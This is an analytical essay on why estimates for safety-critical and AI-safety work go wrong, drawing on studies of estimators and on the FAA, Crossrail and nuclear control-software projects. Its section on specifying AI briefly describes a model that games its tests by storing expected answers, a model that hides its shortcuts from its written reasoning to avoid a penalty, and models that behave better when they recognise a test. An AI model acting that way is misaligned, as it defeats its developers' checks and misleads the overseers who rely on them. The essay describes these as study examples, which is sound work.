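Someone can also be distant from work by lacking the skill to do it. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen tested this at the Norwegian branch of a web-development company. They gave 20 employees the same two-page specification for putting a technical encyclopaedia online. The employees had about an hour to estimate the most likely effort. The company was just starting the project, and none of them knew about it.

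The table gives the average for each role, calculated from the individual estimates.

| Role (five people each) | Average estimate, hours |
|---|---|
| Engagement managers, who deal with clients | 1,487 |
| Designers | 1,204 |
| Project managers, mostly former programmers | 996 |
| Developers | 665 |

The project took 2,365 hours. Estimates from the technical staff (the developers and project managers) averaged 830 hours, and those from the non-technical staff averaged 1,345. The actual time exceeded these averages by 185% and 76%. A gap this large between the groups would occur by chance about once in 50 times. All 20 estimates were too low, ranging from 220 to 2,286 hours.

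The method of estimating may explain part of the gap. Eight of the ten technical staff listed the components of the job and added them up, while six of the ten non-technical staff judged the project as a whole. Adding up components leaves out any that the estimator forgets. Four of the technical staff later said that overlooking activities had made their estimates lower than other people's, compared with one of the non-technical staff. But the difference between the two methods was small enough to be due to chance, and in some other experiments people who broke a task into parts gave higher predictions.

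Reputation may have mattered as well. The company judged developers partly on speed, so a developer could look skilled by giving a low estimate, whereas it judged designers more on the quality of their designs. Employees also got little feedback on how accurate their estimates had been. Seven of the non-technical staff said they usually underestimated, but only four of the technical staff did.

This was one project at one company, and another team might have built the same site in fewer hours. The project was also unusually technical, with 56% of the hours going to technical work, compared with a company average of 35%. Developers and designers did not normally estimate whole projects. Most importantly for premise 2, the non-technical staff had worked in the industry for five years on average, so they resemble an experienced programme officer at a funding body much more than a member of the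 public.

All 20 were also outsiders to this project. The company itself planned for 1,240 hours, and the project overran that plan by 91%. A plan is not quite the same as a most likely estimate, but the company's error was roughly equal to that of the non-technical staff and far smaller than that of the technical staff. The worst estimates seem to have come from people who could program but were not involved in the project.

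### Forecasts of how much AI would help

In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, outsiders made worse estimates than insiders. Before the results were known, Becker and colleagues collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts. The forecasters received a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

The economists forecast that AI would cut task time by 39%, the machine-learning experts 38%, and the developers themselves 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. Work that needed 100 hours without AI would therefore have taken 119 hours, while the experts expected about 62. It would have overrun the experts' forecast by more than 90% and the developers' by 56%. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, and the most cautious of them expected no change.

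The experts had some reason for optimism. Besides the Copilot trial, another trial had found that AI cut the time for coding tasks by 21%, and other studies had found that programmers produced 14% to 51% more with it. Most of these results came from artificial exercises or from counts of code, which can rise without anyone getting more done. The developers in METR's trial were working on large projects they already knew well. Experts who relied on the published results would have been taking the outside view with the wrong reference class.

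The developers also had useful knowledge about individual tasks. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that in METR's later data AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall.

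The 19% increase applies to tools from early 2025 and is out of date. Even for those tools, the range of uncertainty was 2% to 39%. The second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, doesn't supply a current figure, because METR said in February 2026 that it gave an unreliable signal. Many developers would no longer agree to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

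The experts' forecasts were about that trial, so better tools since then don't make them more accurate. But the developers' advantage might not hold with newer tools. Their figure of 24% is closer than the experts' figures when the true saving is below about 31%. With the tools of late 2026 the saving may well be larger, and then the experts' figures would be closer. The trial also tested beliefs about a new technology, and distance from the work may make people more optimistic about a tool without making them underestimate how hard the job is.

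### Experts who estimate for beginners

People can also know a task too well to judge how long it will take someone else. Pamela Hinds called this the curse of expertise. In a 1999 experiment, people predicted how long a beginner would need to learn simple jobs on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. According to a summary by OpenSesame, an online training company, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the beginner's time. Hinds asked experts to think back to when they were learning and gave them a list of problems that beginners often had, but neither improved their predictions.

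The experts split the job into as many steps as the beginners did but thought each step was easier than it was, whereas the technical staff at the web company forgot steps. Roy and colleagues add that Hinds's participants also remembered their own first attempts as quicker than they had been. This fits the argument by Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, that forecasts are wrong partly because people misremember how long past tasks took. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* describes a related problem, in which people's own knowledge distorts their estimates of what novices know.

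Distance from the work matters in AI safety because the people who estimate a task often won't be the ones who do it. An AI company's best engineers may know exactly how to test a model and still badly underestimate how long a hospital's IT department would need to do the same. A hospital manager could easily give a better estimate.

### Independent cost estimates

American law requires an independent cost estimate for major weapons programmes, in addition to the one from the office that runs the programme. NASA also has independent reviewers check the costs of its large projects. These outsiders do not build anything, but many have spent years studying what earlier programmes cost. Their estimates tend to be higher than the programme offices' own.

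That is what one would expect if experienced outsiders are less optimistic. But a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate, as the observers in Study 5 showed. A fair comparison must measure both estimates against the final cost of the programme as originally specified. Otherwise, the higher estimate could seem more accurate only because the military asked for more and the programme grew.

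Independent estimators are further from the work than a programme office, but they also usually have better cost records, and their jobs don't depend on the programme's approval. So even if they were consistently more accurate, distance might not be the reason. A more informative experiment would give both sides the same cost records and measure how much of the difference in accuracy remained.

### Whether records matter more than distance

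The comparisons below are the ones with a known outcome. The figures from Roy and colleagues are medians and the others are averages.

| Comparison | Closer group | More distant group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler and colleagues, assignment | 5.5 days | 8.5 days | 6.8 days |
| Roy and colleagues, counting paper | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Roy and colleagues, spelling | 5.5 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
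| Moløkken-Østvold, web project | 830 hours | 1,345 hours | 2,365 hours |
| Becker and colleagues, effect of AI | 24% less time | 38–39% less time | 19% more time |

Distance alone does not predict which group's estimates will be too low. Access to records of similar work may matter more, in which case anyone who has such records will estimate better than anyone who lacks them. This would explain why Roy's pairs, who had no records, were equally biased, and why students lost their optimism when they had to apply their past experience.

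In Study 5, observers predicted later completion than the students did, but most of that difference did not come from seeing records of the students' past completion times. Observers who saw only a student's plans predicted 8.0 days, which was 2.5 days more than the students themselves predicted. Those who saw the past times but not the plans predicted 8.8 days. The records did not make observers more accurate either, since their average error was 2.7 days with the past times and 2.8 without. The students finished this assignment sooner than they said they had finished similar ones, so their past times suggested too late a date.

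The web company also fits the hypothesis poorly, because its estimators had no database of past projects to consult. The non-technical staff may have remembered whole projects better, but their advantage could equally have come from their method or from having less reason to appear fast.

METR's experts are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they did worse than the developers even though they had access to published results. Those results probably came from different kinds of work and so weren't records of similar work. But if every failure can be explained this way, no result could count against the hypothesis. To be useful to a funder, the hypothesis has to include a way of judging similarity before the outcome is known.

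Experience with a task is much less useful for estimating its difficulty than a record of how long it took. Hinds's experts had the most experience and made the worst predictions, which seems at first to contradict the claim that distance from the work makes estimates worse. But they had not timed beginners, and they misremembered their own early attempts. METR's developers made a similar mistake when they finished the trial still believing that AI had saved them time. They had used the tools for many hours but could not see how long the same tasks would have taken without them.

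The evidence better supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. Timed records from closely similar work can correct an estimate that is too low overall, whoever makes it. But people close to the work often know which tasks will take longer than others, even when all their estimates are too low. Observers in Study 5 matched the students on this, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.64, probably because they had seen the students' own forecasts.

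An estimate can combine a team's knowledge of the job with records of its past errors. *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, AcaWiki's summary of an article by Jørgensen, recommends setting minimum and maximum figures from past estimation errors. If most of a team's earlier projects took between 0.9 and 2 times its estimates, a new estimate of 1,000 hours becomes a range of 900 to 2,000. A funder could make this correction without understanding the code.

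Premise 2 therefore fails as a general rule. Outsiders were clearly more optimistic only in METR's trial, which concerned the benefit of a new tool. In Study 5 they were more cautious, and in most other comparisons of doers with observers they were about as biased as the people doing the work. It is still plausible, more narrowly, that outsiders underestimate a job when most of what they have heard about the technology is good news. Some outsiders to AI safety are in that position, while others hear mainly about AI's dangers. Neither outsiders nor insiders have timed records of a finished project that they could use to correct their estimates.

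## Which parts of safety-critical projects were misjudged

Premise 3 is that estimators misjudge specification and verification more than other activities. The published figures for the projects below break down costs by contract or by cause, not by activity, so they don't test this directly. But two of the projects went wrong so expensively that official auditors spent years investigating why, and their findings narrow down where the estimates failed.

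### Three seconds a year

In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, set out to replace its controllers' computers, software and workstations. It called the main project the Advanced Automation System. Dillingham (1998) reported the FAA's successive estimates in *Air Traffic Control*, written for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

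| Year of estimate | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1988, when IBM won the contract | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
| 1994 | up to $7.6 billion | as late as 2003 |

In 1994 the FAA broke the project up. By then it had spent about $2.6 billion, including $1.5 billion on work that later projects could not use. Because the project was never finished, its overrun is measured by comparing cost estimates. The last estimate was 58% above the one from 1988 and 204% above the first.

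Part of the trouble came from the FAA's requirement that key parts of the system work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. Its rule for existing equipment allowed two hours. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998), IBM tried to meet the requirement with a very complicated design, in which the software had to monitor itself and recover from failures without losing data. By 1994 IBM was having to rewrite every line of code for the new workstations once, on average.

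The FAA later accepted five minutes of failure a year, a hundred times the original limit. So the original requirement was probably a failure of validation too, since it asked for more reliability than the FAA needed. The FAA did something similar with a companion project, a voice communications system for controllers. Li (1993) told Congress in *Air Traffic Control* that the FAA had never analysed how reliable this system had to be. The FAA wanted about four seconds of downtime a year, compared with eight hours for the old equipment. The estimated cost rose from $259 million to $1.4 billion, partly because of this requirement.

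Other requirements also kept changing. The FAA and its contractors modified the main contract more than 300 times in six years, and the FAA struggled to settle even the colour of the display monitors. *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994) says that redesigning the part for airport approach control, after the FAA dropped a plan to merge most of its facilities, would cost $100 million, and extra workstation software would cost another $100 million. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) quotes an earlier GAO figure of $219.2 million for changed requirements.

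If these sums don't overlap, they total about $420 million. The estimate, excluding research and development, grew by $1.6 billion between 1988 and late 1993, so these changes explain roughly a quarter of the growth. GAO attributed much of the remaining trouble to software that both the FAA and IBM had thought would be easier. It is hard to say how much of that trouble was testing, because almost $700 million of the $1.5 billion that the FAA paid under the main contract went on programme management and systems engineering, and the bills did not link this money to any part of the system.

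Outside auditors recognized the risks before the builders did. In 1984 GAO observed that the FAA was committing itself to a design before it had fully defined what the advanced functions would do. Two years before IBM won the contract, GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1986) called the risks unacceptably high and warned of significant cost increases and delays. GAO also asked the FAA to reconsider its most expensive requirements. The FAA reduced or dropped some, saving an estimated $632 million, but kept the three-second limit until 1994.

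The FAA and IBM thought for some time that they were making good progress. They counted the software increments IBM had finished, while the code for the most difficult functions was still unwritten and untested. GAO deserves credit for noticing that the requirements were unsettled, but a warning of risk is easier to get right than an estimate, and an auditor who warns about many projects will be right about some.

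### One part that met its estimate and one that didn't

After the break-up, the FAA turned the workstation part of the project, meant for the centres that guide aircraft at high altitude, into a smaller project called the Display System Replacement. It expected this to cost about $1 billion and finish in 2000. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Slater Dedicates Final Host and Display System Replacement Installation* (2000) gives the cost as $1.05 billion and says the last installation was dedicated in July 2000. The FAA described the project as on time and within budget. It had an interest in saying so, but Dillingham (1999), in *Air Traffic Control*, had already told Congress that the FAA had developed the system within its cost and schedule estimates.

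The FAA had made the job much easier to specify and to check. The new workstations closely copied the old ones, controllers kept their paper flight strips, and new functions could be added later. Most of the main components were commercial products, and the FAA reused about 40% of the software written for the original workstations. The FAA made its estimate after spending six years and about $800 million on those original workstations, so it had much less left to predict than in 1988.

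A related project suggests that relaxing the requirements wasn't enough. The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System, for facilities that handle aircraft near airports, had the same five-minute limit and also made more use of commercial technology. The FAA set its acquisition cost at $940 million in 1996. Nextgov's *DOT inspector slams terminal system* (2003) reported a figure of $1.69 billion, an increase of 80%.

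Figures in Dillingham's 1998 testimony show roughly how much of the early error came from underestimating the amount of software and how much from overestimating the rate of writing it. By February 1998 the estimated amount of software was 50% larger than in November 1996. Raytheon, the contractor, had planned to write 240 lines of code per person-month but was managing 130. Labour is the amount of software divided by the rate of writing it, so the job would take 1.5 × 240 ÷ 130, or about 2.8 times the labour first planned.

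The slower rate alone multiplies the labour by 1.85, more than the growth in the software does. Dillingham attributed the slower rate partly to slow hiring and to staff learning a new software tool. Neither cause is a mistake about specification or verification, so these figures are evidence against premise 3, though the rate may include some hours of testing.

The FAA had misjudged those activities as well. When controllers reviewed the equipment, they raised 98 concerns, including that a pull-down menu hid aircraft positions. The FAA then added an early version of the system for one airport, and that version needed its own tests. The FAA had completed operational testing of the high-altitude workstations 15 months before their planned first use. For the sister system, that testing was still at least several months away in March 1998, nine months before planned first use. That January, 293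 fault reports were open.

### 200,000 documents

The Crossrail project built the Elizabeth line, an east–west railway under London. In 2010 its sponsors, the Department for Transport and Transport for London, agreed £14.8 billion of funding and an opening date of December 2018. Crossrail Ltd, which they had set up to build the line, agreed to the date. By May 2021 the forecast cost was £18.9 billion, 28% more than the agreed funding, and the central section opened in May 2022. The £14.8 billion included a reserve, so the forecast probably exceeded the original estimate of the most likely cost by more than 28%.

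Changes to designs and contractors' schedules on the Crossrail project cost about £2.5 billion between 2013 and 2018, according to *Completing Crossrail* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Nearly £1 billion of this went on settling contractors' compensation claims. Crossrail Ltd had split the job into 36 main contracts and kept the risk of coordinating them, so it could have to pay the firms on one contract for a delay on another.

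A new management team set a revised budget and opening date in April 2019, and the project overran those too. The National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021) concludes that Crossrail Ltd, the sponsors and the contractors all underestimated how complex it would be to join the systems together and show that they were safe, and how long it would take. The central section had about 500,000 assets, such as platform doors and fire alarms, and Crossrail Ltd needed about 200,000 documents to show that they worked safely together.

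The old management had tracked how much of the construction was complete but not how many of these documents were. It had planned for contractors to write them and for Crossrail Ltd to check a sample of about 10%. The new team found that many fell short of the required standard and decided to check them all. Specification was also a problem, because contractors produced some of the documents before the organisation that would maintain the central section existed, so they didn't know what data it would need.

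The new team's plan grew from about 300 activities in April 2019 to more than 10,000 by August. Contractors met only about 30% of their milestones in 2019 and early 2020, yet Crossrail Ltd kept planning for faster progress.

Crossrail Ltd attributes £934 million of the £1.51 billion increase after April 2019 to changes in the schedule, £228 million to the pandemic and £154 million to changes in scope, including work that nobody had known was necessary. The schedule category covers every kind of delay, so the share due to testing is unclear. The costs of individual contracts are more informative. The table lists the six contracts whose costs grew most in pounds after December 2018, when most of the sites looked almost complete.

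| Contract | Target at award | March 2021 forecast | Growth since award | Growth since December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitechapel station | £110m | £831m | 655% | 28% |
| Communications and control | £43m | £263m | 512% | 58% |
| Bond Street station | £111m | £660m | 495% | 67% |
| Signalling | £51m | £236m | 363% | 70% |
| Paddington station | £147m | £649m | 341% | 21% |
| Track, power lines and logistics | £293m | £1,173m | 300% | 25% |
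| All 36 contracts | £3,214m | £9,481m | 195% | 17% |

The targets left out allowances for risk and later additions, which makes all the cost growth since award look worse. These figures only partly fit premise 3. Signalling and communications costs grew much faster than those of the average contract, especially in the last stage, when the systems had to work together. But Whitechapel station's costs grew faster over the whole period. After December 2018, costs rose by £560 million for the three stations, compared with £194 million for signalling and communications. Some of the stations' increase may also have come from integration and paperwork, because each station had about 80 major systems, but the contract totals do not separate that from building work.

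Outsiders gave less warning about Crossrail than they had in the American case. The National Audit Office said in 2014 that the project had started well, but that its success depended on managing the risks. According to a statement in The Independent's *Chris Grayling slammed for 'continual shortcomings' over Crossrail*, Parliament's spending committee had once called the project's oversight a "textbook example" of governance. Crossrail Ltd announced the delay only in August 2018, four months before the line was due to open.

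### Nuclear control software

A regulator has to approve a nuclear plant's safety software before the plant can run. At Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor, approving the control system took years. A consortium of Areva and Siemens had agreed to build the plant for a fixed price of €3 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*. Commercial operation was originally planned for May 2009, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but regular production didn't begin until April 2023.

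The regulator's main concern was easy to state. The automation that protects the plant must not depend on the systems that run it in normal operation, NS Energy reported. The owner and the builders exchanged documents for four years before the regulator approved the overall design in April 2014, when the plant was already about seven years late. *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System* (Dalton, 2014) reported that even then the regulator wanted more analysis of what could happen if the system failed. Much later, during test production, engineers found that the automation needed changes and further tests. World Nuclear News' *Automation adjustments delay OL3 grid connection* reported that this work, too, was taking longer than the owner had said it would.

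Engineering News' *Olkiluoto 3 European pressurised reactor project, western Finland* calls approval of the control system the main cause of the project's recent delays. This claim doesn't explain the earlier delays. It is also weaker evidence than an audit because it appears alongside a schedule update from the builders, who were in a legal dispute with the owner and blamed the owner for not cooperating on the approval. The builders were claiming about €1.9 billion, and the owner was claiming €1.4 billion from them.

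The Darlington nuclear station in Canada is an older case with clearer evidence about specification. Its two emergency shutdown systems were the first in the country to rely on software for the decision to shut down a reactor. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* gives their size as 7,000 lines of code in one programming language and 13,000 in another, which is small for software. The regulator raised concerns in 1987, when the station was nearing completion. To win approval, the utility had to work backwards from the finished code and write precise tables of what the code was supposed to do. The station started up in 1990.

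At Darlington, the regulator saw the problem first, even though it had never assessed software of this kind. Asmis, who used Darlington as a starting point for describing how regulators approve software, explains that they want evidence that the software meets its requirements and does nothing unsafe. A utility that had planned only to test the required functions would have underestimated the work. Darlington is evidence that the utility had left some work out of its plans, but it doesn't show how many hours that work added.

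### Projects chosen because they failed

All of these projects except the workstation replacement are well known because they went wrong. Choosing cases this way exaggerates how often safety-critical projects overrun, and auditors who already know that a project failed will find mistakes in it.

A partial answer comes from the 12 FAA projects that GAO followed because of their size and likely contribution to safety and efficiency. Li reported in 1993 that they were five years late on average. On ten of them, the cost per unit had risen by between 11% and 444%. The Advanced Automation System, whose estimate had doubled by then, does not look exceptional compared with them. The 12 projects accounted for about a third of the FAA's modernisation budget, so they weren't just a few unusual cases.

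Li's list also gives some support to premise 3. A radar to prevent runway collisions was six years late because of continuing software problems. Li added that before 1991 the FAA often committed to full production before testing a system under operating conditions. It had ordered most of its 33 runway radars before controllers could use any of them. But all 12 projects belonged to one agency in one decade, and an agency that managed its projects badly would produce a run of failures even if safety-critical work were no harder to estimate than other work.

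Testing comes near the end of a project, so earlier mistakes tend to surface then. When Crossrail Ltd tested its railway, it found faulty fire doors, equipment that differed from the drawings and work that contractors had never done. The delay appeared during testing, but much of the underlying mistake was about construction. Counting all late delay as a failure to estimate verification would therefore exaggerate the support for premise 3. Cutting tests to meet a deadline makes that support look weaker than it is.

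Testing premise 3 properly would require estimated and actual hours for both programming and verification, from projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. A reliable figure for verification's share of effort under aviation or rail safety standards would not be enough, because the activity that takes more effort can still have the smaller percentage overrun. Suppose a project plans 400 person-months of programming and 600 of verification, and they take 800 and 900. Verification is still more than half of the total, but it overran by 50% while programming overran by 100%.

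For now the premise rests on case studies. They suggest that estimators tend to leave out the work needed to settle the requirements and produce the evidence of safety. Crossrail's managers did not track the assurance documents, and Darlington's owner had to write specifications for code it already had. The cases don't show that specification and verification are always misjudged worst. Raytheon badly misjudged the speed of its programmers, and Crossrail's largest cost increases in pounds were in stations and track.

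Before accepting an estimate, a funder can look for gaps like these by asking whoever will approve the finished system what evidence they will want. World Nuclear News' *TVO prepares for further Olkiluoto 3 delay* reported that workers had completed about 75% of the installation while the owner and the builders were still arguing over approval of the control system.

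## Specifying what a safe AI system must do

Premise 4 is that advanced AI is harder to specify and verify than older safety-critical systems, and that new tools don't offset the added difficulty. Specification comes first because a system can't be checked against a requirement that nobody has written down. Missing and misunderstood requirements caused dangerous faults long before language models existed.

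### Requirements faults on two spacecraft projects

In 1993, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a study of software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, two uncrewed missions to the outer planets. A later summary, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), lists 87 safety-related errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. An error counted as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

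Most of these errors were functional faults, in which the software did the wrong thing in some situation or did nothing when it should have acted. Very few were slips in the code. Lutz traced 62% of the functional faults on Voyager, and 79% on Galileo, to developers who had missed or misunderstood a requirement. Most of the other errors occurred at the interfaces between the software and the rest of the spacecraft, often because someone had misunderstood how the hardware behaved.

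Suppose a spacecraft's software must close a fuel valve when a sensor reports high pressure. The programmer can implement this rule perfectly, and the spacecraft can still be lost if the sensor fails and nobody has decided what the valve should do then.

The timing of the tests inflates these percentages somewhat. Programmers had already tested the separate modules and removed most of their coding slips, so a disproportionate share of the remaining errors came from requirements. The study also counted errors rather than hours, so it can't show that anyone underestimated the work of writing requirements. The engineers caught these errors before the software went into use, which suggests that their process worked fairly well.

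Planning for specification as a phase that ends would be a mistake, though. Lutz and Mikulski argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that developers of complicated critical systems keep discovering requirements during deployment and afterwards. The FAA's controllers, for example, were still raising concerns about their new screens when the equipment was nearly ready. An estimate that allows six months for requirements at the start and nothing afterwards leaves out this later work.

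### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Conventional software can be specified after it is written, even if its requirements are poor, because the code is a complete statement of what the program will do. At the Darlington nuclear station, the utility could derive precise tables of the software's behaviour from about 20,000 lines of code.

Nobody can do that with a large language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, which training adjusts in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The developers choose the documents, tasks and scoring rule, but they don't write the resulting behaviour.

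They do write down the behaviour they want. OpenAI has a document called the Model Spec, which sets out principles for its models, and it tests whether the models follow them. But a principle such as "do not mislead the user" still has to be turned into something a tester can check, and no list of checks covers every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies, meaning evaluations and observations in more limited settings. (How many tests a given safety claim would need is a separate problem.)

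The scoring rule in training is a proxy too. If a developer rewards a model for writing a program that passes 20 tests, a program that stores the 20 expected answers gets full marks. If that program might receive a million different inputs in use, it could score 100% in training and be right on 0.002% of them. The developer can add hidden tests to catch this trick, but then has to anticipate the next one. Formal proof has the same limit, since it can only show that a system meets its written specification.

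A developer can also choose a sensible rule and apply it to the wrong thing. For example, a company might want to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally apply the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before answering. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would see fewer, even if the model took as many as before.

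In this invented case, it is clear enough that the model is meant to take fewer shortcuts. Even if the specification states this correctly, someone still has to check what the training actually penalised and find a way to count shortcuts without relying on the model's own account of them. An estimate of the work should include both tasks.

A proxy can overstate or understate how safely a model behaves. Researchers worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. But OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they gave inaccurate estimates of how often a model would misbehave.

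A serious counterargument is that language models may need less specification than conventional programs, because they can often work out what a vague instruction was meant to achieve. A conventional program does exactly what its code says, so its developers must foresee every case. A capable model asked to tidy a folder usually doesn't need a written rule against deleting the family photographs.

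Some of Anthropic's figures fit this argument. The company automatically scores its models for misaligned behaviour, and lower scores are better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which is also their order by underlying model size. The score falls by about 16% from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2. But models have also become more aware that they are being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to better behaviour.

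Relying on a model to interpret instructions mainly saves work in writing requirements. Someone still has to check whether the model's reading of an instruction matches what people meant in cases where a wrong reading would be dangerous. For a system that tidies folders, this approach may well be worthwhile. For one that runs a power grid or does its own AI research, the check is a long investigation, and it is hard to say whether it takes more hours than writing the requirements would.

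### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act gives a rare chance to compare officials' expectations about specifying AI with what happened. The Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Many of its requirements are too vague to check as written. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness.

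Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that follows a standard the European Commission has formally accepted can presume it meets the part of the law that the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The deadline was the end of April 2025.

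The two standards bodies missed the Commission's deadline. The first of the main drafts did not go out for public comment until October 2025. That month the bodies shortened their procedures for the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. On that plan the work would take about 43 months, 87% longer than the Commission had allowed.

Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules as well, from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once the standards and other guidance were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply then even if some standards are still missing.

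The 87% overrun is not strong evidence that officials underestimated the job, because April 2025 was a target. The Commission wanted standards in place well before the rules applied, and its staff may privately have expected them to take longer.

The delay also has an explanation that has little to do with AI. European standards bodies work by consensus among national delegations, and people lent by their employers do much of the drafting. A new standard commonly takes about three years, so 23 months was too short for a standard on almost any subject. The Commission also made its request more than a year before lawmakers finished the Act, so the committee began work while the text was still changing. Standards for the EU's 2017 law on medical devices were delayed too. The Commission asked for them by 2024 and later moved the date to 2028, although engineers had been specifying medical devices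 for decades.

Politics played a part in the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years, and by then the Commission had made cutting regulation one of its priorities. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. A government that wanted a delay for other reasons could cite the missing standards to justify it.

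The order in which the drafts appeared favours technical difficulty as an explanation for the delay. The first draft to reach public comment covered quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. Drafts on what the system itself must achieve took longer. Procedure alone would probably have delayed all the drafts about equally. But the committee could borrow from other industries' quality-management standards, which gave that draft a head start. It had less to borrow for the Act's requirement to protect people's fundamental rights, which product standards had seldom dealt with.

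Procedure probably explains most of the missed deadline, and politics probably explains a good part of the postponement. The episode is decent evidence that officials allow too little time for writing technical requirements, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason.

The cost estimates are harder to judge. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it used the example of a high-risk system costing €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the supplier €6,000–7,000 and that verification would cost another €3,000–7,500. Together these are 5–9% of the system's price.

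A study the Commission ordered from outside researchers put the cost of meeting all the requirements at about €29,000 for the same system, or 17% of its price. The Commission's own figure was lower partly because the Commission assumed that suppliers already did some of the work, and partly because it counted human oversight separately, as a cost to whoever uses the system. The study also estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

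Later in 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act, warned that a small company with one high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. That is roughly the study's upper figure for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for one year. Researchers who worked on the study objected that many companies already had a quality management system and would not pay for it again.

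The highest of these figures is more than 25 times the Commission's total, mostly because the two cover different things. Quality management is a cost per company, so if it costs €330,000, a company with 20 high-risk systems would pay €16,500 per system and a company with one would pay the full amount for that system. A small company that builds medical software has probably already paid for it, because the law on medical devices also requires quality management.

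None of these estimates can be checked until the high-risk rules apply and companies know their final costs. All of them also came before the standards. In 2021 nobody could know what tests would be required to show an "appropriate" level of robustness, so any estimate of the cost was partly a guess. The Commission's number could still turn out about right for a hospital buying an AI system with a narrow purpose. It is unlikely to hold for a general-purpose model adapted to a high-risk use, where the supplier may not know what the model learned in training.

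### A limit on capability

Specifying how capable a model may become before its developer has to stop is much simpler than specifying safe behaviour, but the people who build the most advanced models disagree about how to do it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on a measure called perplexity and other measurements. The companies would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

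Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1 would score zero.

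OpenAI measures its models' prediction loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, where the probability would be about 50%, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

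He argues for the measure because it lasts. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4, whereas developers have tracked perplexity for years. It also doesn't depend on guessing which skill will turn out to be dangerous. But this leaves no principled way to choose the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as observing that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. An engineer can set a gap in a lift door at four inches because of the size of a child's body, but there is no comparable reason to stop at 0.70 rather than 0.72.

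OpenAI's leaders soon adopted the idea. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It calls perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ, to be used alongside other evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

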